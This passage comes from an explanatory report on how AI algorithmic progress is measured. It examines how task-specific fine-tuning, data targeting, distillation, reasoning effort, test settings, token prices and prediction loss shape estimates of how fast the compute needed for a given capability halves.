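Changing the format of a test had a similar effect. ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text) normally don't show models a list of options. The model's answer is whichever option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage over older ones in this format. When the researchers put the same questions into MMLU's format, with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Switching MMLU to the format without listed options cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorised questions are an unlikely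 explanation, because the questions were the same in both formats. Newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

### From a gap in scores to a halving time

The average training dates of the two groups are about 11 months apart. If an older model scored 50% on both benchmarks, a newer model with the same compute would score 57.3% on MMLU and 69.1% on GSM8K. At the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.79, and with a correction for guessing on MMLU, these gaps look like 3.3-fold and 10-fold savings in compute. That implies halving times of about six and three months, both well within the range of published estimates. After equal training on the kind of task being tested, there is no measurable saving from which to calculate a halving time.

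Progress at the frontier shrank almost as much. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all 56, and measured the area between the two curves. Fine-tuning reduced that area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, leaving between a sixth and a fifth of the apparent gain. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a sixth of the gain means a sixth as many halvings, so a halving time of six months would become three years.

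### How far the result reaches

In the paper's appendices, the researchers repeated the comparison on five more benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. They reused the models they had fine-tuned for MMLU and GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead at equal compute | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | about 0 |
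| GSM8K | 19.1 points | about 0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 points | about 0 |
| MuSR | 1.5 points | about 0 |
| BBH | 2.5 points | 1.5 points (not significant) |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

After fine-tuning, two-thirds of the lead remained on MMLU-Pro and about four-fifths on MATH Level 5. Corrections of that size would lengthen the regression estimates given earlier from 6.7 to about 10 months for MMLU-Pro and from 5.6 to about 7 months for MATH Level 5. The true corrections may be larger because the practice material did not closely match the tests. For instance, most of its questions had four options, whereas MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

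Results for 36 instruction and chat models were similar to those for base models. The lead fell from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

Equal practice may also hide real progress. The mathematics problems came from collections published in 2023 and 2024, so the older models received material that did not exist when their developers trained them. If developers had learned to produce better training data in the meantime, the older models would gain that improvement through practice, and the comparison would show no difference. Developers also train many newer models on more text than is ideal for their size, which makes the models cheaper to run but wastes some training compute. These models may therefore need better methods just to match older ones at equal compute.

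The finding of no difference is also imprecise. A separate regression estimates the remaining lead on GSM8K at zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a true lead of six points would still fit the data. At the MMLU-Pro slope, a six-point lead corresponds to a twofold reduction in compute, or one halving in about 11 months.

The same fine-tuning also closed a 9-point gap on MMLU between models trained on both English and Chinese and models trained mainly on English. But models with more compute still scored higher afterwards, so the fine-tuning didn't erase every difference between models.

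### Preparing models with reinforcement learning

The choice of training examples can change a model's benchmark score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

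One proposed method needs almost no practice material. The model first does reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. It then practises on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers, and earns a reward when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Varying the single question changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than one point. Models also did about equally well on questions held back from the practice, which suggests they were not just fitting the questions they had seen.

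Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several models that other researchers had built by training it further. In published scores, those models led the original by an average of 27 points. After equal preparation, nearly all of that lead disappeared. This supports the 2025 result but is weaker evidence about halving times, because it compares an original model with its descendants rather than older models with newer ones. The preparation also resembled the training that had produced many of the descendants, so some convergence was to be expected.

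One descendant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent advantage after the models received equal training on the kind of task being tested, so some gains do persist. In this case, though, they depended on the training of the much stronger model it was distilled from.

### Whether the gain counts

A halving time measured on GSM8K fairly describes progress for a developer who wants a model to solve school mathematics problems, because that developer can now get one for less compute, whether the saving comes from a new architecture or from a million practice problems. But using the same figure for AI in general assumes that the gain carries over to tasks nobody has measured.

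*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares Llama 2 with a newer model, Qwen3. Their architectures and training set-ups are practically identical, but Qwen3 is far better on benchmarks, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to larger data sets that match the tests much more closely. He compares this to a child prepared since birth for one exam, who will beat an equally gifted child who has never been to school, even without having seen the exam questions. He suggests that Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers.

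In an Apple experiment reported in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and trained models on the top tenth. Across more than 500 training runs, this cut the compute needed to reach a given average score on those benchmarks by a factor of 2.1 compared with a standard quality filter, and 4.7 compared with no filter. Leaked questions explain little of this reduction, since removing text that matched the tests changed the average score by only 0.2 points.

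Suppose two models come out a year apart, and only the later one uses data selected this way. A true rate of 3× a year would look like 6.3×, and the estimated halving time would be 4.5 months instead of 7.6. The 2.1-fold gain may understate the effect of targeting, because the standard filter's creators had also chosen its examples by trial and error on benchmarks.

Targeting ten benchmarks made training more efficient for those ten, but the resulting models did worse on 39 others than models trained with the standard filter, averaging 44.2 against 46.3. When the researchers instead targeted the 39 and tested on the original ten, the models matched or slightly beat those trained with the standard filter. In these experiments, the gain from targeting carried over to other tests only when the targeted tasks were wide-ranging.

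Reinforcement learning can have similar side effects. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) gives scores for several models before and after such training. One model rose from 46% to 80% on MATH500 but fell from 61% to 34% on legal tasks and from 64% to 7% on a test of whether statements about a table are true. Guessing would score about 50% on the table test, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Training in one subject doesn't have to harm performance in others, though. Two other models, which started from a different base model, improved on mathematics and slightly on the table, legal and financial tests.

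Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks that developers' efforts to do well on benchmarks should make estimates of progress slightly lower, "but not by that much", because models generalise to some extent. He admits that he can't be more precise. His view fits the 2025 result better if task-specific training brought a one-off gain. Scher's threshold line at 5 points runs for 29 months and falls 16× a year. If that fall includes a single 3.3-fold gain from such training, like the one on MMLU, the remaining fall is about 10× a year, and the halving time rises only from 3.0 to 3.7 months. If developers instead get a new 3.3-fold gain every year, the remaining fall is below 5× a year and the halving time is more than five months.

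How much of a gain to subtract also depends on what the practice taught. Most of the MMLU gain came from learning to pick lettered options, which is of little use outside exams, so that part should be subtracted from any estimate meant to describe knowledge. Practice with mathematics problems teaches a skill people may want, so there is a better case for counting that gain.

### Better data or better algorithms

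Millidge based his claim on experience in the field and offered no measurements. He proposed testing it by training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture on data from each of those years, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

*pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small experiment of this kind. The experiment combined training recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, used up to 10^19 FLOP per run, and tested the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and the newest recipe 3.7-fold. Over six years, those reductions correspond to halving times of about 20 and 39 months.

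Together, the newest recipe and data improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over the period, which is less than the 44-fold product of their separate gains. The combined halving time is about 18 months, far longer than most estimates for language models. The authors give several reasons why they may have underestimated the efficiency gain, including that some innovations only help in larger models and that they left out synthetic data.

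The experiment also shows that "better data" partly means data better suited to the test. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, program code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, a set of web pages linked from Reddit. The authors think papers and code do little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and they expect different data to work better for programming tests.

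Data selection may matter less at the frontier. In Apple's experiments, the best share of web text to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to 30% at 10^23 FLOP, because larger models benefited more from variety.

A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also gives data a large role. Nanochat, a small model built seven years after GPT-2, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at a six-hundredth of the cost. The essay's guess is that better data contributed a factor of 8 and better learning algorithms a factor of 5, with cheaper hardware and faster software accounting for the rest. If so, the compute requirement fell 40-fold, a halving time of 16 months. Without the better data, it would have fallen 5-fold, a halving time of 36 months.

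### The teacher's compute

Some of the most useful training data comes from other models. In distillation, a small "student" model can learn to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the one token that came next in the text. Developers can also train the student on synthetic data, which is text or worked solutions written by the teacher.

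DistilBERT, mentioned earlier, nearly matched BERT with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT itself. For simplicity, suppose the student had matched its teacher exactly and come out a year later. If the teacher took 100 units of compute and the student took 3, the halving time depends on how many students share the teacher's cost:

| Treatment of the teacher's compute | Compute charged to the student | Halving time |
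|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 | 2.4 months |
| Divided among 100 students | 4 | 2.6 months |
| Divided among 10 students | 13 | 4.1 months |
| Charged to one student | 103 | No halving |

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied when distillation saves compute. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss. Distillation beat ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to an amount of student compute that grew with the student's size. A developer who needs one small model and has no teacher is better off training it the ordinary way. A halving time that leaves out the teacher's training compute therefore makes sense for a company that already has a teacher, but it doesn't apply to a developer starting from nothing.

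The omission affects at least one of the falls in compute described earlier, the 50-fold fall between Flan-UL2 and Minitron 4B. Busbridge and colleagues list Minitron among the model families trained by distillation. If training its teacher took as much compute as training Flan-UL2, counting all of that compute toward Minitron would eliminate the fall.

Distillation from teacher models whose compute isn't counted probably doesn't explain all the estimates of fast progress. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid progress. Those exclusions are only as reliable as developers' disclosures about their training data. Ho is not yet convinced that data improvements are large enough to account for the measured rates.

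## Changes in how the test is run and scored

The same model can get very different scores on the same questions, depending on how the prompt is worded, how long the model may run, which tools it may use and what counts as a right answer. Whoever runs the test chooses these settings. If the settings differ between an older model and a newer one, the difference affects the estimated halving time, even though the benchmark's name is the same.

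### What the name leaves open

Changing the prompt can change a score as much as a year of progress does. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, reports that GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly with five worked examples in the prompt and about 37.7% with none. After a correction for guessing, the gap is 0.50 log-odds, which looks like a 4.3-fold saving in training compute at the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.79.

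Testers also have to turn a model's output into an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues used the letter from A to D to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability, so the model always gave a valid answer and never wrote out its reasoning. Artificial Analysis, the firm whose index Scher used, asks models to finish with a line such as "Answer: A". Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a program that searches for that line, tries eight looser patterns if it doesn't find one, and takes the last match in case the model corrected itself. A stricter program would mark some correct answers wrong.

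For questions without listed options, a second language model often judges whether the answer matches the official one. Artificial Analysis replaced several of these judges in August 2026 and reported that the better grading raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later, it raised the time limit on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs had been failing. Correcting faulty questions similarly affects scores.

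The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how many must succeed. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts. If the tester averages single attempts, the model scores half a point on that problem. If one success in five attempts is enough, it gets the full point 97% of the time, and if all five must succeed, it gets the point 3% of the time. Artificial Analysis averages single attempts on most of its tests but requires five successes on at least one test.

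In agent tests, where a model works through many steps on a computer, the software around the model sets further limits. Artificial Analysis limited each attempt on one such test, Terminal-Bench Hard, to 100 rounds of action and a million input tokens. For the test's successor, the firm allowed 250 rounds and dropped the token cap. It says such limits mostly stop models stuck in a loop, and it sees no consistent effect on performance.

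Mismatched settings can appear within a single chart. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the small model gpt-oss-20b with the older o3-mini on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. In the chart, gpt-oss-20b scores 98.7% with tools and o3-mini scores 86.5% without them. Without tools, gpt-oss-20b scored 91.7%, so tools account for more than half of its 12-point lead. An analyst who copies only the scores into a database will miss the footnote that explains the mismatch.

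Some of these differences disappear when one organisation runs all the tests. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions and no worked examples, whereas OpenAI used its own system prompt and the highest reasoning setting for its main gpt-oss results. But Artificial Analysis limits most non-reasoning models to 16,384 output tokens, while reasoning models may write as much as their developers allow.

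### One model at two levels of effort

Users can set gpt-oss-20b to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes how much it writes before answering. OpenAI tested the model at each level. The last column converts the score gap between low and high effort into training compute, using the MMLU-Pro slope. The figures for MMLU and GPQA Diamond are corrected for guessing, since both offer four options per question.

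| Benchmark (no tools on the first three) | Low effort | High effort | Looks like a saving of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8% | 71.5% | 10× |
| AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 91.7% | 5,000× |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2% | 10.9% | 20× |
| MMLU | 80.4% | 85.3% | 3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4% | 60.7% | 16× |

Because benchmarks have different slopes, all these factors are rough, and the one for AIME is too large to take literally. Still, a tenfold saving on GPQA Diamond would equal about two years of progress at 3× a year, and this one comes from changing a setting on a finished model.

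The effort setting can also determine whether a model reaches a threshold and so appears on that threshold's line. With a 50% threshold on SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-20b fails at low effort but passes at medium effort, with a score of 53.2%.

### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, its first reasoning model, which came out in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much training compute o1's reasoning was worth:

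1. Fit an S-curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models.
2. Find the compute at which that curve reaches o1's score.
3. Divide it by the compute used to train GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about 9×. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

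A tenfold gain from reasoning greatly shortens the halving time estimated from a short trend. If other progress cuts the compute needed by 3× a year and only the later of two models reasons, models released a year apart will show a 30-fold saving. That gives a halving time of 2.4 months, instead of 7.6 without the gain from reasoning. If the models are two years apart, the estimate is 3.7 months.

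But the reasoning model also does more work per question. With extended thinking off, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning it on increased its output another 10 to 20 times. Epoch AI compared the two modes and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that this gives training too much credit, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes longer answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths to estimate what it would score if it wrote no more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He credited training only with the improvement at that length.

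| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

If the same shares applied to the logarithm of a tenfold gain, training would account for a factor of 1.5 on MATH Level 5, 2.4 on GPQA Diamond and 1.2 on Mock AIME. The exact shares depend on a straight line through a few points, which cannot hold near 0% or 100%. They also depend on the assumption that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

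Ord also says that the training taught the newer model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, so his split doesn't mean that the older model could have made up the rest by writing more. It is unclear how much better this is than brute force. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* guesses that o1 does better, but finds little evidence for it in OpenAI's published data.

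### Whether reasoning belongs in a training trend

Scher's threshold lines use each reasoning model's score at its highest effort. When Shah questioned this, Scher replied that reasoning is an improvement in method like any other, and that nobody would remove the transformer from an earlier trend because later models were more likely to use it. He also thinks the cost of answering matters little for catastrophic risks. He cites a study in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. An attacker would care more about whether a model can do the job at all than about whether it costs $2 or $24.

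Shah answered that catch-up progress is supposed to describe the cost of getting a given benefit. Training compute used to be a good proxy for that cost, but with reasoning models it no longer is. He would rather look at tasks that are economically useful today, where he thinks the cost of running a model does matter.

Ord also points out that a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but somebody has to pay for a longer answer every time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* accepts this but argues that rising token use can be misleading, because a model that completes a two-day task will write more than one that completes a two-hour task, just as a person would need more hours. The post therefore proposes measuring a model's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. Its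 author suspects that most progress in 2025 did not come from raising that share, although the post's graphs use invented data.

Redwood Research's distinction matters less for a fixed benchmark, because the tasks stay the same size. If a newer model writes 20 times as much to answer the same GPQA question, the extra compute is part of what it needs to reach that score. Whether to count the gain depends on what the halving time is for. A regulator who wants to know how much training compute is enough to build a dangerous model should include it, because users can let the model think for longer. A company comparing the total cost of two models should include it only if it also counts the compute used to generate answers.

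### gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

In a comparison over a longer period, Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU than GPT-3 did in 2020, with about the same training compute. Epoch AI used GPT models without reasoning to estimate how much MMLU scores rise with compute. From this, it estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by around 2× to 5× a year, a halving time of 5 to 12 months.

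GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b took about the same compute to train, as claimed. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. OpenAI's model card implies that gpt-oss-20b took slightly more than 210,000 processor-hours. If the processors ran at 30% of their peak speed, that is about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

GPT-3 saw five worked examples and had to choose a letter immediately, while gpt-oss-20b could reason before answering. The table shows how the compute-halving estimate varies with the test settings, using the MMLU-Pro slope and treating the models' training compute as equal.

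| GPT-3's prompt | gpt-oss-20b's effort | Rate per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Low | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Five examples | High | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| No examples | Low | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| No examples | High | 5.4× | 4.9 months |

The change in settings between the first and last rows multiplies the apparent saving by 13. The effect on the yearly rate is moderate only because the models came out more than five years apart. If they had come out two years apart, the same factor would multiply the yearly rate by 3.6.

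However, reasoning does not seem to make gpt-oss-20b use more compute per answer than GPT-3. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token it reads or writes. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters for each token, but gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion, so it can process 49 tokens with the compute GPT-3 needs for one. If the five examples and the question came to 800 tokens, GPT-3 used as much compute to read them as gpt-oss-20b would use to process 39,000 tokens. Even on AIME's hard problems, gpt-oss-20b averages a little over 20,000 tokens of reasoning at high effort. In this comparison, the compute used for training and the compute used for answering both point to real progress.

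GPT-3 was not trained to answer questions. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model from the same year, was trained on other question sets and scored 48.9%, 5 points more than GPT-3. Some of gpt-oss-20b's lead over GPT-3 therefore probably comes from task-specific training. However, later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so a curve drawn through them probably makes the estimated rate of progress too low.

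### The price of a fixed score

Companies that run models for customers usually charge by the token, so prices offer a way to measure the computation that goes into answers. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI, and token prices from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis' web pages. For each model, they used the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Each price change counts as a new data point, so GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models. SWE-bench Verified has only 21, from 19 models.

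They then fitted the regression

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = b₀ + b₁ × (log-odds of the score) + b₂ × (years since the start) + error

At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−b₂) each year. For the main results, Gundlach and colleagues kept only models on the price frontier, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They then removed two influences that have nothing to do with better methods:

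| Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the price frontier | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The second row is meant to remove the effect of competition. Any company can run an open-weight model, so providers cannot charge much more than their costs, and a fall in price should mostly reflect better technology rather than lower profit margins. For the third row, the researchers assumed that hardware costs for the same performance fall by 30% a year. Excluding that decline, the cost of reaching a given score falls by about 3× a year, halving about every 7 months.

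The hardware correction may be slightly too large. Judging by its source's title, the 30% figure is the yearly improvement in performance per dollar, so cost falls by only 23% a year. Using 23% would leave a gain of about 3.5× or 3.6×.

The choice of models is a bigger source of uncertainty. The 90% intervals for the last row run from about 1.4× to 8× and cover only models on the price frontier. With all open-weight models included, the adjusted figure drops to 1.9× on Mock AIME and to 0.85× on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of a given score rose. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers of the other models were often aiming at something else, such as speed. The rate also varies with the level of performance, as it does for training compute. Before any adjustment, costs on GPQA Diamond fell 31× a year for the best group of models and 1.7× for the weakest. SWE-bench Verified has too little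 data to show whether costs fell.

This method corrects the main fault of a training trend that includes reasoning models. If a model generates ten times as many tokens to reach the same score, it costs ten times as much at the same price per token. The method also works for closed models whose training compute is secret.

On GPQA Diamond, log-odds among models on the price frontier rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 at constant cost, so about half the improvement accompanied higher spending. On Mock AIME, holding cost constant lowered the rate only from 2.6 to 2.2. This seems to conflict with Ord's finding that longer answers produced 92% of the gain there, but Ord compared the answer lengths of two models, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked prices across the market. The cost of running whichever model had the highest score rose 3× to 18× a year.

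A price-based estimate leaves out training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and one with 65 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.5 × 10^23. If both get the same score with answers of the same length, the smaller model uses about an eighth of the compute per answer. Its lower price would look like great progress, even though it took more compute to train.

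Price is not even a reliable measure of the compute used for answering. Scher compared two Qwen models, and the newer one wrote about seven times as much but used only about 3 billion parameters per token instead of 72 billion, so it should have needed about a third of the operations per question. It still cost more to run, because providers charged a similar amount per token for both. Contamination and task-specific training affect this method as much as any other, since the scores come from the same benchmarks.

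*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this price-based halving time of seven and a half months beside Epoch AI's eight months and the six months implied by Amodei's guess. Their agreement only weakly supports any of them, because Epoch AI's figure is for the compute needed to train a model, while the price-based figure is for the cost of running one.

### A forecast on a changing index

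In the comments on Scher's essay, Shah responded to Scher's forecast with another that could be checked against later models. Both forecast the least training compute with which any model would reach 65 on the Artificial Analysis index by 29 September 2026. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

| | Forecast | 80% interval | Implied halving time |
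|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 3.3 months (2.0 to 6.2) |
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 2.8 months (1.6 to 12) |

Artificial Analysis repeatedly revised the index, which Shah had assumed would behave fairly regularly during the year. The 65.9 is from version 3.0, an average of ten tests. In January 2026, version 4.0 dropped three of them, including MMLU-Pro, and added harder ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 73 on the old version, according to Aigazine's *AI Model Index Shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Leading*, and led the new one with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. An analyst who overlooked the revision and treated the index as a single test would read the 22-point drop as a 16-fold loss of training compute, using the MMLU-Pro slope.

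More revisions followed in June, August and September. By the date of the forecast, only three of the original ten tests were left. They made up a quarter of the total weight, and Artificial Analysis had changed how it graded all three. In October, version 5.0 removed these three as well, replacing one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, with a refined version.

The forecast can't be scored fairly as worded. In September 2025, a score of 65 was within reach of an efficient open model, but on the index as it stood in early August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63. Read literally, a forecast about catching up would now require a higher score than any model had reached.

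Someone could still test what Shah and Scher had in mind, most directly by running the ten original tests, with the original grading and limits, on efficient models released by 29 September 2026. An easier way would be to use DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on a later version as the new threshold, although the newer tests measure somewhat different abilities. Old models may also have no score on the latest version. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka (2026) found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 110 models in his collection at the beginning of November.

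Either test would also need training compute figures, because a small model may still have taken a lot of compute to train. Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, highlighted in August Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters and scored 52. GPT-5.2 scored about the same on version 4.0, so Qwen 3.8 27B would probably have passed 65 on the old scale. To stay within Shah's interval, its developers could have trained it on at most about 6 trillion tokens. They used 36 trillion for Qwen3. Training a model of this size on that much text, with all parameters active, takes 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took a year earlier.

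## Prediction loss as the single measure

Prediction loss avoids many of the errors described so far, because nobody has to write questions or mark answers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for 50% and 1.39 for 25%. The prediction loss is the average over every token in the test text. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the prediction loss.

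Loss is continuous, so a model that raises the probability of "chocolate" from 25% to 30% gets a lower loss even if it would still have guessed another word. Unlike a benchmark score, loss has no ceiling at 100% and doesn't depend on an answer key that may contain errors or on a reasoning-effort setting. A model that can't solve a single FrontierMath problem still has a finite loss, so very old and very new models fit on one scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, OpenAI points out that by GPT-4, models had largely saturated the benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, while loss remained informative. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also considers loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the main training run on large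 amounts of text.

### Eleven years of language models

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months. Their estimate is based on three standard test texts. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 come from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank is an older collection of mostly newspaper articles. Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, had the loss, publication date, parameter count and training data size needed for the analysis. They then kept at most three models per paper, so that a paper with many similar models would not count too heavily, which removed about 50 more.

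They started from a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The floor E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

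Ho and colleagues added progress in methods by letting both terms shrink over time:

loss = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. One year of better methods multiplies the parameter term by e^(−a), the same effect as giving the model e^(a/α) times as many parameters. The parameters needed for a given loss therefore halve every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and the data needed likewise halves every (β/b) × ln 2 years. The two rates of decline add up to the rate for compute.

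The researchers compared about 90 versions of this equation. They fitted each version to all the models except one, predicted that model's loss, and repeated this for every model. The version they chose has separate values of A and B for each test text but a single rate of progress, and it accounted for about 91% of the variation in the losses of the left-out models. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. As a check, they calculated how long better methods take to lower the loss as much as doubling compute would, and got 8.6 months.

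Most versions, including the chosen one, set the floor E to zero. The data were too noisy to estimate it, and Ho and colleagues found that leaving it out made no practical difference to the halving time.

The eight-month halving time is an average over a long period, and the rate over shorter periods is hard to estimate from the data. Splitting the data at 2017 produced a much faster estimated rate of progress after that year than before, but splits at other years showed only small differences. The estimate also implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, and no comparison in the data shows a gain even half as large. Such a comparison could hardly exist, because nobody trained huge models with 2014 methods.

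Much of the information comes from one design change, the transformer. This architecture, introduced in 2017, was worth a 7.2-fold saving in compute, or nearly two years of progress. When Ho and colleagues removed all transformers from the data, the halving time was still 8.8 months, but the confidence interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means methods got worse, so it is unclear from the remaining data whether there was any progress.

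### Why the published interval is wider

Ho and colleagues round the 95% interval to 5 to 14 months in the preprint's abstract. In the version they published at a conference later in 2024, they give a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. In yearly rates, the range widened from 1.8×–5.3× to 1.5×–64×. The change in confidence level can't explain the wider range, because a 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval from the same analysis.

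The published abstract doesn't explain the change, but the published interval probably includes uncertainty about which equation to use. The preprint's narrow interval assumes that the chosen equation is right. When the researchers pooled the results of the ten best equations, the median was 7.8 months and the 95% interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, which is similar in width to the published one. In its summary of the preprint, Epoch AI says that dozens of equations gave a wide range of rates and that narrowing this range would take much more and better data.

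The wider interval is the better choice because several equations predicted the losses about equally well. It still leaves out errors that all the equations share. For example, Whitfill objects that developers with better methods may systematically choose larger or smaller data sets, which could bias the estimates from every equation.

### Tokenizers and familiar text

Loss per token depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the test text into tokens. Suppose an old tokenizer splits a passage of code into 1,000 tokens and a new one splits it into 950. Two models, one using each tokenizer, predict the passage equally well, with a total loss of 900 each. The loss per token is 0.90 for the model with the old tokenizer and about 0.95 for the model with the new one, which looks worse only because the same total is divided by fewer tokens.

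The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the text's length in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. If the passage is 4,000 bytes long, both models have a loss of 900 / (4,000 × ln 2), or 0.32 bits per byte. An analyst can convert published losses this way only if the developer also reports how many tokens the test text contained.

The models in Ho and colleagues' data differed in their tokenizers, in how their developers had cleaned the text, and in how much of the preceding text they could use when predicting each token. Ho and colleagues left out non-standard tests, and their main results hardly changed when they allowed for tokenizers and the length of the preceding text. They acknowledge that researchers may have moved towards more favourable settings over time, but think the measured gains are too large for that to explain.

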